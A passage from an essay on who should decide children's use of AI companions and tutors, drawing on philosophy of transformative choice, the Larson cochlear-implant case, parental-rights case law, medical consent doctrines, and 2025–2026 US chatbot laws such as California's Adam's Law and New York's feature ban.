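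The reasoning seems to depend on a principle Harman calls Reflection for Desires. Under this principle, I should prefer something now if I can reasonably expect that I will reasonably prefer it later, when I am no worse informed and no worse a judge. Harman thinks the principle is false because people can reasonably be attached to the traits that made them who they are, even traits it would have been better for them not to have. Their gladness shows that they value the life they got, but another life might still have been better.

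She also excludes cases in which the later gladness is unreasonable or rests on misleading evidence, such as when a drug makes someone pleased with terrible choices. That exclusion matters for AI companions. A young man may say, perhaps rightly, that his companion was the best friend of his childhood. But if it told him for eight years that nobody else understood him, it partly shaped that opinion.

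Howard doesn't share Harman's view that it is worse to be deaf, and instead thinks parents go wrong by looking only at the future that follows from one choice. In Howard's example, an old clown from the Fratellini circus family said on French television that his father had broken his legs when he was a boy so that he would walk comically, and he blessed his father for it. The father could perhaps have predicted that gratitude, but it doesn't excuse him. Howard thinks a parent should consider the child's attitudes in all the relevant futures, including those in which a boy with broken legs grows up hating the circus.

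Here is how that might go for the two AI cases. The entries are guesses about what people would probably think.

| Upbringing | The adult who had it | The adult who did not |
|---|---|---|
| Reading help that kept a pupil in school | Glad | Wishes someone had provided it |
| A companion in place of most friends | Content, or lonely and resentful | Glad to have been spared it |
| Broken legs for a clown's son | Grateful, or crippled and bitter | Horrified at the idea |

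The reading help does well on this test because both of the adults the child might become favour it. With the companion, each adult may endorse the childhood they had, so something else has to decide between them. One candidate is how easily each could change their mind. A woman with friends can try a companion any evening, but a woman who has only ever had a companion would have to learn at 25 what most people learn at nine by falling out with each other. Feinberg's concern is more convincing in this form than as a demand for the maximum number of options.

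People who have had an experience can help others decide whether to have it. In *Transformative Experiences and Reliance on Moral Testimony* (2015), Harman argues that a woman who cannot imagine motherhood can still choose rationally by relying on what mothers say about it. She also considers the objection that mothers are biased witnesses because they are reasonably glad that their own children exist. The most useful witnesses may be people who have lived both ways, as Heather Artinian has with implants. Teenagers who used an AI companion heavily and then gave it up could tell parents what life was like with and without it.

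### The same few systems for millions of children

A father with odd opinions influences his own children, but teachers, neighbours and other children's parents dilute the effect. Feinberg thought that an ideal neutral state would let "the largest and most random possible assortment of influences" work on a child. General chatbots, however, come from a handful of companies. Vosloo and Aptel describe how Meta built its assistant into Instagram, WhatsApp and Facebook, and how India quickly became the assistant's largest market. They warn that biases in such systems could unintentionally shape children's beliefs and even their sense of identity. Developers also deliberately choose how their chatbots behave. Anthropic, for instance, trained its model Claude to be curious, open-minded and thoughtful. Most parents would be happy with those traits, but very few people had a say in them.

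Experiments show that machines can influence children, at least briefly. Anna-Lisa Vollmer and colleagues (2018) had children aged seven to nine judge the lengths of lines, an easy task on which they scored 87% when alone. When small robots in the room gave wrong answers, the children's score fell to 75%, and about three-quarters of their mistakes matched the robots' answers. Adults did not follow the robots. Alexis Hiniker and colleagues (2021) had a character on a tablet teach 22 children aged five to ten to say "bungo" when it talked too slowly. Most of them later tried the word on a parent who was talking slowly, but few tried it on a researcher they hardly knew, so they had learned a new way of speaking from a machine and had a fair idea of when to use it. Neither experiment followed the children for long, so neither shows that values or speech habits learned from machines last.

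The evidence on whether AI makes people more alike comes from adults. Maurice Jakesch and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write about whether social media is good for society. Those who used a writing assistant set to favour one side wrote more in favour of that side and leaned further towards it in a survey afterwards. Dhruv Agarwal and colleagues (2025) gave AI writing suggestions to 118 people in India and the United States. The tool tended to suggest pizza as a favourite food and Christmas as a favourite holiday, and the Indian participants' writing moved towards American style.

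Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser (2024) gave some writers story ideas from an AI. Readers rated the resulting stories as more creative, especially those by weaker writers, but the stories were also more alike. If the same happens with children, a parent who looks only at their own child won't notice the loss of variety. A right that belongs to each child individually also wouldn't cover this loss well, because no particular child's future would have narrowed.

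There is some reason to doubt that AI will narrow children's views. National curricula, school textbooks and television also gave millions of children the same material, and nobody has compared their effect with that of chatbots. A chatbot can also widen a child's world. For a teenager whose family won't discuss evolution or homosexuality, it may be the only patient source of another view. Even a bland, widely shared set of opinions broadens what that teenager hears, though it may narrow what a child with talkative parents and a good library is exposed to.

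### Is there anything like Deaf identity here?

There is a strong case that children who grow up with AI have no equivalent of Deaf culture. Deaf people have their own languages and institutions, and a shared memory of how hearing people have treated them, while children who use the same chatbot share only a supplier. Those children are also the majority, whereas Deaf people are a small minority whose numbers depend on what hearing parents decide about implants. A deaf child without an implant is still deaf and needs somewhere to belong, which Deaf culture offers. A child without a chatbot has no corresponding need, and parents who refuse an AI companion aren't keeping their daughter from a community that would see her as one of its own.

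Some users of companion apps find real company in online groups where they swap advice. But these groups depend on a product that one firm can withdraw, and few people would want to raise children in them. A teenager who can't speak and writes with an AI's help might reasonably call the AI part of his voice. If he feels he belongs to a group, however, it is more likely to be other disabled people than other users of the software.

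People who grow up with AI companions could still form an identity around that experience. By 2045 there will be adults who had companions from infancy, and some may resent hearing their childhoods described as a harm. Harman describes a similar argument made by some deaf adults. They are glad nobody cured them as babies, and they argue that because this preference is reasonable, everyone should have shared it at the time. Since there is nothing special about them, they conclude that nobody should cure any deaf baby. Harman's reply to the parents of Stevie applies here too. One can value these adults as they are, agree that their attachment to their own lives makes sense, and still choose differently for the next child.

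Speakers of small languages may have the most reason to recognise the Deaf objection. In Sparrow's Babel fish story, a community lost its language although each child did better. Something similar but milder could happen to a family that speaks Welsh at home if the best tutor teaches best in English and the children begin doing their homework, and then thinking about it, in English. No child would be worse off by any measure a school keeps. Such parents might sensibly accept a somewhat weaker tutor in their own language. Unlike anyone deciding about companions, they can ask grandparents what the children would be giving up.

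## What does the law let parents decide for a child?

In most countries, parents decide for their children unless someone shows a good reason to stop them. They could turn down the best tutor because it taught in English, for example, and would not have to defend that choice. American judges have developed this presumption in parents' favor over a century, mostly in disputes about school and religion. It is harder to uphold in medicine, where doctors can sometimes show that a parent is probably making a mistake.

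### Where the presumption comes from

In 1922 Oregon's voters passed a law that required nearly all children aged 8 to 16 to attend a public school. A Catholic order that ran private schools sued, as did a military academy. In *Pierce v. Society of Sisters* (1925) the US Supreme Court unanimously struck the law down as an unreasonable interference with parents' freedom to direct their children's upbringing. The state could still inspect schools and require every child to attend one.

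The Court limited parents' authority in *Prince v. Massachusetts* (1944). Sarah Prince, a Jehovah's Witness, broke child labour laws by taking her nine-year-old niece, who was her ward, to offer religious magazines on the street. Eight of the nine justices upheld her conviction, three of them for different reasons from the majority's. The majority wrote that parents may become martyrs themselves but may not make martyrs of children who are too young to choose. Feinberg's right to an open future, proposed 36 years later, rests on much the same idea.

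The Amish parents in *Yoder* won partly because they could claim freedom of religion as well as the parental right. Justice Douglas dissented in part, because only one of the three teenagers in the case had told the trial court what she wanted.

*Parham v. J. R.* (1979) concerned a Georgia law that let parents admit a child to a state mental hospital. To guard against healthy children being confined by mistake, the Court required a neutral person, who could be a doctor at the hospital, to interview the child, check that admission was justified and review the case periodically. It did not require a formal hearing. The majority reasoned that parents have the judgment a child lacks, and that affection generally leads them to act in the child's best interests. The Court accepted the same procedure for children in Georgia's own care, although they had no affectionate parent to protect them.

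*Troxel v. Granville* (2000) concerned whether a judge could override a parent's decision because he disagreed about what was best for the child. Washington State let anyone ask a court for the right to visit a child. Two grandparents wanted more time with their late son's daughters than the girls' mother would allow, and a judge granted them more because he thought it best for the girls. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled for the mother, noting that nobody had alleged she was unfit and that the judge had given her opinion no special weight.

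### Rulings since 2025

Parents have recently won several disputes with schools. In *Mahmoud v. Taylor* (2025), the Supreme Court sided with Maryland parents who wanted, for religious reasons, to take their children out of lessons using storybooks with gay and transgender characters. According to the Ohio School Boards Association's *U.S. Supreme Court Remands Amish Vaccine Case*, the justices then told a lower court to reconsider Amish families' challenge to New York's vaccination rule for schoolchildren. That case may test *Prince*, in which the majority said that religious freedom does not include exposing a child to infectious disease.

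The U.S. Supreme Court's *Mirabelli v. Bonta* (2026) also protected parents with no religious objection. Under California's policies, a school could tell parents that their child was living as another gender at school only if the child agreed. One couple found out from a doctor after their daughter attempted suicide. Six justices thought the parents would probably win, because parents have a right to take part in decisions about their child's mental health. They let an order against the policies stand while the appeal continued. Justice Barrett stressed that this view was preliminary.

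Seven weeks later the Court declined to hear a very similar case from Massachusetts, which the parents had lost, according to Religion Clause's *Certiorari Denied in Challenge to School Policy on Gender Transitioning Students* (2026). That does not mean the Court approved the result, but for now parents in California and Massachusetts have different rights. Keaveney (2026), in *Supreme Court Holds Schools Likely Required to Inform Parents*, thinks *Mirabelli* has made the law less certain.

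In her *Mirabelli* dissent, Justice Kagan pointed out an awkward contrast with *United States v. Skrmetti* (2025). Parents in that case relied on the same precedents to seek gender-related treatment for their children that Tennessee bans for minors, but the Court would not hear that part of their case. The recent victories have gone to parents who wanted to be told about something or to keep a child out of it. It is unclear whether the parental right would help a parent who wanted something the state had prohibited, which could matter if states ban AI companions for minors.

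On 7 December 2026 the Supreme Court is due to hear a case about when parents can sue at all. *Transgender rights return to the Supreme Court through unexpected question* (Gooding, 2026) explains that a Washington law lets shelters contact the state's child welfare department, instead of the parents, about a runaway seeking gender-related or reproductive care. The department must then try to notify the parents. None of the suing parents' children has run away, and the state says shelters have made no such calls in over three years. The parents argue that the law reduced their authority as soon as it passed.

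Cai, Ziegler and colleagues' *Brief of Legal History and Family Law Scholars as Amici Curiae* (2026), which supports the state, describes parental rights as fundamental but "far from absolute". It cites an 1839 Pennsylvania case in which the judges refused to release a girl from a reformatory to her father.

### The Larson case

The fullest test of whether a court could order a cochlear implant took place in Michigan in 2002. *Hearing the Deaf* (Ouellette, 2011) describes how it began. Lee Larson, a deaf single mother, used American Sign Language at home with her young sons, Christian and Kyron, who were also deaf. The local signing programme had no room for the boys, so they went to a school that taught only through speech. They could not communicate with anyone there, and officials suggested implants. Larson looked into the operation and decided against it because she wanted her sons to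 grow up in Deaf culture and thought they could choose for themselves when they were older. Their father agreed.

According to McClellan (2002), in *Deaf mom gets the 'no' she wants*, Larson left her sons with a friend for a week in 2001 while she was out of the state, and nobody could reach her. The friend apparently abused them. A court found that Larson had neglected the boys and, with her agreement, placed them in foster care while she took parenting classes. The foster parents did not use sign language.

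The court also appointed a lawyer for the boys, Joseph Tevlin. In April 2002 he asked Judge Kathleen Feeney to order implants. Michigan Protection and Advocacy Service's *Amicus Curiae Memorandum of Law Asserting No Jurisdiction* (2002), a brief supporting Larson, quotes his claim that the "window of opportunity" ran from birth through age four. The boys were three and four when the judge ruled. The prosecutor supported Tevlin and argued that Larson's refusal was medical neglect. The state foster care agency told the judge that its policy left elective surgery to parents.

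Feeney heard five days of testimony. The state's expert said that the language areas of the boys' brains would not develop fully without implants. The Michigan Deaf Association presented evidence that the brain needs language rather than sound, and that signing meets this need. Harlan Lane, the academic who had written against implants in 1997, testified that children born deaf "do not do well with this device" (Hall, 2002, *Michigan Judge Rules Deaf Boys Needn't Undergo Surgery*). Later results showed this was much too pessimistic. Lane also warned that the surgery would rule out a future treatment to restore natural hearing, and he was right about children with OTOF deafness.

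On 4 October Feeney said she had "no doubt it would be in their best interest" to have implants, but refused to order them. Michigan Legislature's *MCL 722.124a* allows only a parent or guardian to consent to elective surgery for a foster child unless there is an emergency or a court has permanently ended the parent's rights. Feeney did not think that running out of time for the implants amounted to an emergency. She was also worried that Larson, who had said she would take no part in the after-care, might shun the boys. Larson denied this. Her lawyer asked what she was supposed to do with two children she could not communicate with.

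A finding about the boys' best interests was therefore not enough to override their mother. The earlier finding of neglect was not enough either, because it was unrelated to her ability to decide about implants, which nobody disputed. But Feeney said she would decide about the surgery herself if Larson permanently lost custody. The boys might then have had the operation on the same medical evidence, because no parent would have had the authority to refuse it.

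Feeney's suggestion that the boys move to a school programme that taught sign language received less attention. They had spent months among teachers and foster parents they could not understand. This seriously endangered their first language, and ending that danger did not require surgery.

A county judge's ruling does not bind other courts, but Michigan Courts' *Child's Medical Treatment*, a guide for judges, gives the same rule. Ouellette, writing in 2011, knew of no court that had ordered an implant against a parent's wishes. But judges in Iowa and Mississippi had treated a child's lack of an implant as relevant in abuse and custody cases.

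Parents without a clear statute on their side may do worse. Law professor Josh Gupta-Kagan argues that poor families who face the removal of a child get weaker protection in practice than middle-class parents who sue schools (*Gupta-Kagan on Parental Rights for All Parents*, Legal Theory Blog, 2026).

### When judges overrule parents

American judges overrule parents when a child's life is at stake. Ouellette cites a Washington case about Jehovah's Witnesses who refused blood transfusions, and a Massachusetts case in which the court ordered chemotherapy for a child who would certainly have died within months without it. Judges rarely intervene when parents choose one medically supported option over another. In 1979 New York's highest court let the parents of an eight-year-old boy with Hodgkin's disease replace standard chemotherapy with a special diet and laetrile, a substance made from apricot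 kernels, and he died the next year.

A court may overrule a parent even when the child's life is not in danger. In 1972 the same New York court approved surgery on a 15-year-old's severely disfigured face although his mother, a Jehovah's Witness, refused the transfusions he would need. He had been out of school for years. It is hard to find one rule that explains both New York decisions, which is partly why medical ethicists have tried to write a better one.

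### Best interests, harm and discretion

Judges use the best-interests standard mainly when no single adult has a prior claim to decide, for example when divorcing parents both want custody. One objection to applying it to ordinary family decisions is that nobody could meet it. A father with three children and one free evening cannot do what is best for each of them, and he doesn't wrong the two who miss out. The American philosopher Loretta Kopelman replies that this objection reads the standard too literally, and that the standard requires only a reasonable choice among the options a family has.

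Her reply doesn't remove the disagreement about values. The witnesses in Feeney's courtroom disagreed about how well implants work, which research can settle, but also about whether a child needs to hear in order to live well.

In 2004 Douglas Diekema, an American paediatrician, argued that the state needs a different standard from the one that guides a good parent. He proposed the harm threshold, and said that the state should override a refusal of treatment only when all of these conditions hold:

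1. The refusal puts the child at significant risk of serious harm.
2. The harm is imminent, so somebody must act immediately.
3. The treatment is necessary to prevent the harm.
4. There is proof that the treatment works.
5. The treatment carries no significant risk of serious harm itself, and its balance of benefits and burdens is much better than that of the parents' option.
6. No less intrusive option that the parents would find more acceptable would also prevent the harm.
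7. The state would intervene in the same way in all similar cases.
8. Most parents would agree that the intervention was reasonable.

Tevlin's request fails the sixth condition, since a school that taught in sign language would have protected the boys from the worst harm, which was having no full language. The second condition, that the harm be imminent, is harder to apply because harm that builds up over years seldom looks imminent on any particular day. Nothing terrible was going to happen to the boys that winter, but the best time for an implant was passing.

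The British bioethicist Giles Birchley argues that harm is no clearer an idea than best interests. Whether Larson was harming her sons depends on whether leaving a deaf child deaf is a harm or only a missed benefit, and the two sides disagreed about that.

English judges have rejected the harm threshold. In 2017 the parents of Charlie Gard, a baby with a rare genetic disease, wanted to take him to the United States for an experimental treatment. Their lawyers argued that a court could stop them only if the plan was likely to cause him significant harm, but the Court of Appeal held that his best interests decided the matter. An English judge who shared Feeney's opinion could therefore have ordered the implants, but might still have refused. In 1996 the Court of Appeal declined to order a liver transplant for a baby who was likely to die without one, partly because his mother opposed it and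 would have had to look after him for years.

Lynn Gillam, a clinical ethicist in Melbourne, uses the term "zone of parental discretion" for decisions that fall between the best one and a harmful one. Parents' decisions within the zone should stand even if the doctors think them second-best. Under her method, hospital staff ask whether the parents' choice would probably harm the child, and then whether overriding the parents would be worse for the child than accepting their choice. Larson's refusal seems to fall inside the zone. An implant needs years of therapy with a willing family, and a forced operation might have left the boys without good speech and estranged from their mother.

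The lower edge of Gillam's zone is a harm threshold, so Birchley's objection applies to it too. Her second question also favors stubborn parents. Because Larson refused to help with after-care, the operation was a worse idea than it would have been for the child of a mother who objected but would have cooperated. Taking that refusal into account may be right for the child, who has to live with their mother, but it is unfair to parents who would cooperate. The zone helps doctors decide when to give way, but it doesn't help a conscientious parent choose among the options inside it.

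### The child's own say

In 1995, the American Academy of Pediatrics said that a doctor seeking a child's assent should help the child understand the illness in terms suited to their age, explain what will happen, check that the child has understood and ask whether the child is willing. If the treatment will go ahead regardless, the doctor should say so and not pretend to offer a choice. Assent covers very different degrees of agreement, from a seven-year-old who nods to a 15-year-old who has thought about it for a week.

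English law lets some children make some decisions themselves. In 1980 the government advised doctors that in exceptional cases they could prescribe contraception to a girl under 16 without telling her parents. Victoria Gillick, a Catholic mother with five daughters under that age, took the health authorities to court. She lost in the House of Lords in 1985 by three votes to two. Lord Scarman wrote that a parent's right to decide yields once the child has enough understanding and intelligence to grasp fully what is proposed.

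Doctors call a child under 16 Gillick competent if the child understands a treatment well enough to consent to it. They assess competence separately for each decision, so a 13-year-old may be competent to agree to a filling but not to heart surgery. No fixed age applies below 16. From 16, a separate statute lets young people consent to treatment themselves.

A child who is competent to consent to treatment does not have an equal power to refuse it. In 1992 the Court of Appeal authorised treatment for a 16-year-old with anorexia against her will. Lord Donaldson had earlier compared consent to a key that unlocks the door to treatment. The young person and the parents each hold a key, so a refusal by one need not stop the other from consenting. Critics find it odd that a girl can be mature enough to accept an operation but not to decline it. In effect, judges respect the child's choice only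 when it agrees with medical advice.

Some American states have a similar mature-minor rule. In 1987 Tennessee's Supreme Court ruled that a 17-year-old had validly agreed to treatment for her back pain without her parents. It presumed that children under 7 lack the capacity to consent, that those from 7 to 14 probably lack it, and that those over 14 probably have it. Evidence about a particular child can rebut the last two presumptions.

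American states also let minors consent to certain kinds of care, such as treatment for sexually transmitted infections. Legislators passed these laws mostly because teenagers would otherwise avoid care, so the laws don't depend on whether a particular teenager is mature. Washington has warned the Supreme Court that a ruling for the parents in the pending case could invite challenges to such laws.

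Some evidence supports drawing a line at about 14. Lois Weithorn and Susan Campbell (1982) asked 96 people aged 9, 14, 18 and 21 what they would decide in several cases of medical and psychological treatment. The 14-year-olds reasoned about as well as the adults. The nine-year-olds did less well, though they often reached sensible conclusions. However, the choices were hypothetical and the participants were healthy and calm. Later work suggests that teenagers judge worse than adults when they are excited or when friends are watching.

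Article 5 of the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child (1989) requires states to respect parents' role in guiding a child in a way that fits the child's "evolving capacities". A parent's authority should therefore shrink as the child becomes more able. Article 12 gives every child who can form a view the right to express it on all matters that affect them, and requires adults to give it due weight according to the child's age and maturity. The UN committee that monitors the treaty says no minimum age applies, and that adults should recognise play, drawing and facial expressions as ways of expressing a view.

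The weakness of Article 12 is that adults decide how much weight to give a child's views, and can listen politely and then do what they had already planned. Still, it would have given Christian's and Kyron's wishes a formal place in the Larson case, even though they were only three and four.

The United States signed the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child in 1995 but has never ratified it. Bruce Baker, an American expert on school funding, argues in *Parents' Rights?* (School Finance 101, 2026) that the Supreme Court has spent a century deciding how much control parents get and has almost never asked what the child is owed. *Mirabelli* fits this criticism fairly well, since the pupils' wish for privacy came up only as an interest of the state.

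### Choices that parents cannot make alone

Some decisions are too serious for a parent's permission to be enough. The clearest example is sterilising a child who has no medical need for it. In 1992, Australia's High Court considered the case of a 14-year-old girl, known as Marion, who had a severe intellectual disability. Her parents wanted surgeons to remove her womb and ovaries to prevent pregnancy and menstruation. The judges held that only a court could authorise the operation, because it is irreversible, a wrong decision is fairly likely and would have very grave effects, and the parents' interests as carers may conflict with the child's.

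Washington State's Supreme Court had reached a similar position in 1980. It required a judge to find strong evidence that the person could not decide for herself, was likely to need contraception and could not use any less drastic method. An independent guardian also had to represent her. Even so, in 2004 surgeons at a Seattle hospital removed the womb of a severely disabled six-year-old, known as Ashley, with her parents' permission and an ethics committee's approval. The hospital admitted in 2007 that it should have obtained a court order first. Diekema was one of the ethicists it had consulted.

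Parents also cannot authorise female genital cutting, which is a crime in the United States and Britain whatever the family's reasons. In *Parham* a neutral doctor had to confirm the parents' choice. In these cases the law adds a safeguard because the decision is hard to undo or the parents may have interests of their own.

A cochlear implant is also hard to undo, and parents can authorise one without a judge because the law classes it as treatment. That classification assumes that deafness is something to treat, which Deaf critics dispute.

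### Research on children

American rules on parental permission are more detailed for research than for treatment, because the main purpose of research is to gain knowledge that helps other people. The federal regulation, 45 CFR 46, subpart D, dates from 1983 and binds researchers funded by the Department of Health and Human Services. The FDA has nearly identical rules for trials of drugs and devices. A review board at the researcher's institution places each study in one of four categories.

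| Type of study | What must also be true | Whose permission |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal risk | Nothing further about the balance of risk and benefit | One parent is enough |
| More than minimal risk, with possible direct benefit to the child | The benefit justifies the risk and compares well with the alternatives | One parent, if the board agrees |
| Slightly more than minimal risk, with no direct benefit | The study is likely to yield vital knowledge about a condition the child has, through experiences similar to those the child would have anyway | Both parents |
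| Any other study | It could help with a serious problem that affects children, and the federal health secretary approves it after consulting experts and the public | Both parents |

Minimal risk means no more harm or discomfort than people ordinarily experience in daily life or in routine examinations. Where the table lists both parents, one is enough if the other is dead, unknown, incompetent or not reasonably available, or if only one has legal responsibility for the child.

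Researchers must also obtain the child's assent whenever the board judges that the children are capable of giving it, based on their age, maturity and psychological state. The regulation sets no minimum age, though many boards start at about seven. The child must actively agree, so silence does not count. A board can waive assent when the study offers an important health benefit that the child could not get outside it, so a six-year-old with cancer cannot refuse the only promising drug.

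Many classroom studies are exempt from these requirements because they examine normal educational practices in ordinary school settings and are unlikely to harm pupils' chances of learning the required material. A school can therefore often compare two ways of teaching fractions without asking each parent.

Judges have sometimes been stricter than the regulation. In the 1990s, researchers in Baltimore studied cheaper ways to reduce lead paint in rented homes and measured the lead in the blood of young children who lived there. Two families sued. In 2001, Maryland's highest court ruled that parents could not consent to research that offers a child no benefit and carries any risk. The court later explained that it meant any risk beyond a minimal one. That standard would prohibit research in the third category in the table, and critics said it could stop valuable research into childhood diseases.

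Under the federal categories, a trial that asked teenagers to stop using an AI companion for a month would probably count as minimal risk, so one parent's permission and the teenager's own assent would be enough. A trial that gave companions to lonely 12-year-olds would be harder to approve. The researchers would have to persuade a review board that the children might benefit enough to justify the risk of attachment, and then get each child's agreement. A company can sell the same companion to the same children without a review board's approval, because selling a product is not research.

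## Whom do current rules put in charge of a child's AI use?

Companies that sell AI companions are not bound by the rules for research, but a growing number of governments require them to get a parent's permission or leave out certain features. Most of these requirements date from 2025 or 2026. Under some, each parent decides, while under others, lawmakers decide for every family. Schools and companies decide much of what remains. The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) lists nearly 126 chatbot bills in 37 American states this year, so many more rules may follow.

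### Parental permission under federal law

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) amended its children's privacy rule, COPPA, in 2025, and companies had until April 2026 to comply with most of the changes. Companies already needed a parent's permission to collect a young child's data. They now need separate permission to share it with another company, unless the service can't work without sharing it. The FTC stated that this exception never covers sharing a child's data to train AI. A mother can therefore let a toy company process her son's voice but refuse to let other companies train a model on it.

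The COPPA rule has two large gaps for AI. It applies only to services that are aimed at children or that know a user is under 13, so a general chatbot that officially excludes younger children usually has no duty to check users' ages. It also exempts voice recordings that a company uses only to answer the child and then deletes at once. A talking toy that collected nothing else and kept nothing could chat with a three-year-old every day without a parent's permission under COPPA.

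A bill now before Congress would give parents control of their child's chatbot use until the child turns 18. Senators Ted Cruz, a Republican, and Brian Schatz, a Democrat, introduced the U.S. Senate's *CHATBOT Act* (2026) in April. If a 15-year-old wanted a chatbot account, the company would have to notify his mother and get her permission, which she could withdraw later. She could also set up a family account, which would let her limit his time, choose how long the chatbot remembers what he tells it and read every conversation. Without a family account, the settings would stay at their most protective level. A child under 13 could use a chatbot only through a family account. The bill doesn't require the child's own agreement.

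The bill would also require companies to close existing accounts that lack a parent's permission and delete the data, though users could ask for a copy during the next 90 days. A teenager whose parents ignored the notice would lose any companion in the account, much as Character.AI's younger users did in 2025.

The bill exempts products limited to education, so it would probably not cover Khanmigo but would cover ChatGPT when a pupil uses it for the same homework. It applies only to services whose primary function is a chatbot, which seems to exclude the assistants inside Snapchat and WhatsApp. It doesn't require age checks, although a company would be liable if a reasonable person in its position would have known that the user was a minor.

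The Senate Commerce Committee unanimously approved the CHATBOT Act after adding duties to limit obscene content and material help with suicide (Senate Commerce Committee, *Cruz, Schatz's CHATBOT Act Advances to the Senate Floor*). The vote appears to have taken place on 5 August 2026, when the committee also approved the Kids Online Safety Act (Hagen, 2026, *Senate panel approves Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act*). The full Senate does not seem to have voted on the chatbot bill since. The House passed its own package on children's online safety in June, by 267 votes to 117. That package omits a provision senators consider essential, the duty of care, which is a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent harm to minors (Stanciuc, 2026, *US House passes kids online safety package, setting up a Senate fight*).

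### California's defaults

California's first AI companion law, SB 243, took effect on 1 January 2026. It gave companies extra duties only for users they knew to be minors. Companies had to tell these users that they were talking to AI, remind them every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable measures against sexually explicit content. A person harmed by a violation could sue for at least $1,000, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*.

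On 10 September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 1119, known as Adam's Law after Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide after months of conversations with ChatGPT. Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill in 2025 because he thought it would effectively ban children from using the technology. In his veto message, reprinted in a later California Legislature analysis, he promised to work on another bill. "Parents can't compete," he said when he announced Adam's Law along with 12 other laws on children's internet use (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media*). OpenAI supported Adam's Law.

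Adam's Law requires companies to either determine each user's age or give every user the protections meant for children, defined as anyone under 18. Eichen and Leong (2026) explain in *Adam's Law* that most apps will get the age from the phone's operating system, which collects it when someone sets up an account. For chatbots in a web browser, companies will have to follow state regulations due at the end of the year, and the draft regulations don't accept a user's own statement of age as proof. Eichen and Leong expect the law to cover some general chatbots as well as companion apps, because its definition depends on what a chatbot can do.

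The bill text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) divides control between parents and legislators. By default, a child's chatbot has memory and notifications switched off and is limited to one hour per session and two hours a day. Only a parent with a linked account can change these settings. From 16, a user can return to a stored conversation as long as the company doesn't use it to build a lasting profile. The controls must let parents block access completely for a child under 16, but not for a 16- or 17-year-old.

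Parents can't waive the law's limits on chatbot behaviour. Companies must take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from expressing romantic interest in a child, claiming to have feelings, flattering excessively or encouraging the child to rely on it for emotional support. They must also assess the risks to children before they release a chatbot. If a company decides that a child is in imminent danger of suicide, it must either notify a linked parent and tell the child it is doing so, or connect the child directly to a crisis line.

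Most of these duties begin on 1 July 2027, but the repeal of the old duties towards known minors takes effect on 1 January. So for six months, California will apparently have no companion law requiring break reminders or measures against sexual content for children. The requirement for a suicide and self-harm protocol continues throughout.

Independent auditors must check companies' compliance by 2029 and every two years after that, but companies with revenue below $500 million are exempt until 2032. The bankrupt Character.AI would presumably have been exempt. The first audits will therefore probably cover general chatbots from the largest firms and miss many of the specialised companion apps, where users seem most likely to form strong bonds.

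### New York's ban on features

New York leaves much less to parents. The New York State Senate's *S. 9051-B* (2026) bars companies from offering 12 "unsafe" features to anyone under 18, or to anyone whose age they haven't checked, even with a parent's permission. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill on 28 October 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. LaCasse's *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* confirms that she signed this version.

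Several of the banned features are common in today's companions. The law bars a chatbot from suggesting that it has human emotions, implying that it has a personal relationship with the child, flattering the child, or asking unprompted questions about the child's feelings. It also bars the chatbot from using health information or personal matters that the child mentioned in an earlier session or more than 12 hours ago. If a girl told a companion on Monday that she dreaded her swimming lesson, it could not ask on Wednesday how she had felt about it. The law covers speech as well as text, so the talking toy that told a sad three-year-old it was "a happy little bot" would probably break it too.

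The table compares New York's law with the other two texts.

| | Adam's Law | New York's 2026 law | CHATBOT Act, as introduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | Signed, mostly in force from July 2027 | Signed, in force from January 2027 | Awaiting a Senate vote |
| Age checks | Required, unless every user gets the protections | Required, unless every user loses the features | Not required |
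| Memory | Off until a parent turns it on | No personal matters from earlier sessions | Parent chooses how long it lasts |
| Parent can read chats | Not required | Not required | Required in family accounts |
| Who can go to court | Public prosecutors, harmed children and their parents | State attorney general | FTC and state attorneys general |

### Other states

The other states mostly regulate disclosure and crisis response. *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) compares the laws that existed before Adam's Law and New York's October law. Those in New York, California and Hawaii were already in effect, while those in Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Iowa, Idaho, Nebraska, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington start in 2027. All 12 require companies to disclose that the user is talking to AI and to respond to signs of suicidal thinking.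 Ten also require extra protections for minors, generally including tools that let parents manage privacy and screen time.

Connecticut comes closest to banning AI companions for minors outright. A company there may not offer a minor a companion if it could reasonably foresee that the chatbot is capable of certain harmful interactions. This test is hard to meet because a chatbot built on a large language model can occasionally produce almost anything. Elsewhere, a company usually complies if it has taken reasonable measures, even if a harmful interaction still occurs.

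### Schools

When a school supplies the AI, it usually consents on the parents' behalf. The FTC has long advised that a school may give COPPA permission in place of parents, as long as the company uses the data only for the school's educational purposes. This practice still rests on guidance. The FTC proposed writing it into the COPPA rule in 2024 but dropped the idea the next year because the Department of Education was planning its own changes to student privacy rules.

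The main student privacy law, the Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act of 1974, normally requires a parent's written permission before a school shares a pupil's records. But it makes an exception for companies that do work the school would otherwise do itself, under the school's direct control. A district can use this exception to give pupils' names and marks to an AI tutoring company without asking parents.

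No federal law gives parents a general right to take their child out of lessons that use AI. A district can offer one, and many parents will succeed just by asking a teacher. Parents with a religious objection have a stronger claim since *Mahmoud*. One federal law lets parents inspect teaching materials and withdraw a child from some surveys about sensitive matters such as mental health. Congress wrote that law with questionnaires in mind, so it is unclear whether it applies to a tutor that asks a pupil how he is feeling. Ohio required every district to adopt a policy on AI by July 2026, but districts decide most of what goes into it.

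In California, Adam's Law may give parents control of a chatbot's settings even in class, if the school gives pupils a general chatbot that meets the law's definition of a companion. The law exempts colleges that supply a chatbot only for teaching but has no such exemption for schools. If parents choose different settings, the same chatbot could remember last week's work for some pupils in a class and not for others.

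### Companies

Outside these rules, each company chooses its own age limit. Anthropic requires users of Claude to be 18, while OpenAI sets the limit for ChatGPT at 13 and tells younger teenagers to get a parent's permission. In 2025, Google began offering its Gemini chatbot to children under 13 whose parents manage their accounts. It emailed parents that they could switch Gemini off and would be notified when their child first used it. Children had access unless a parent switched it off, so a parent who missed the email had in effect agreed.

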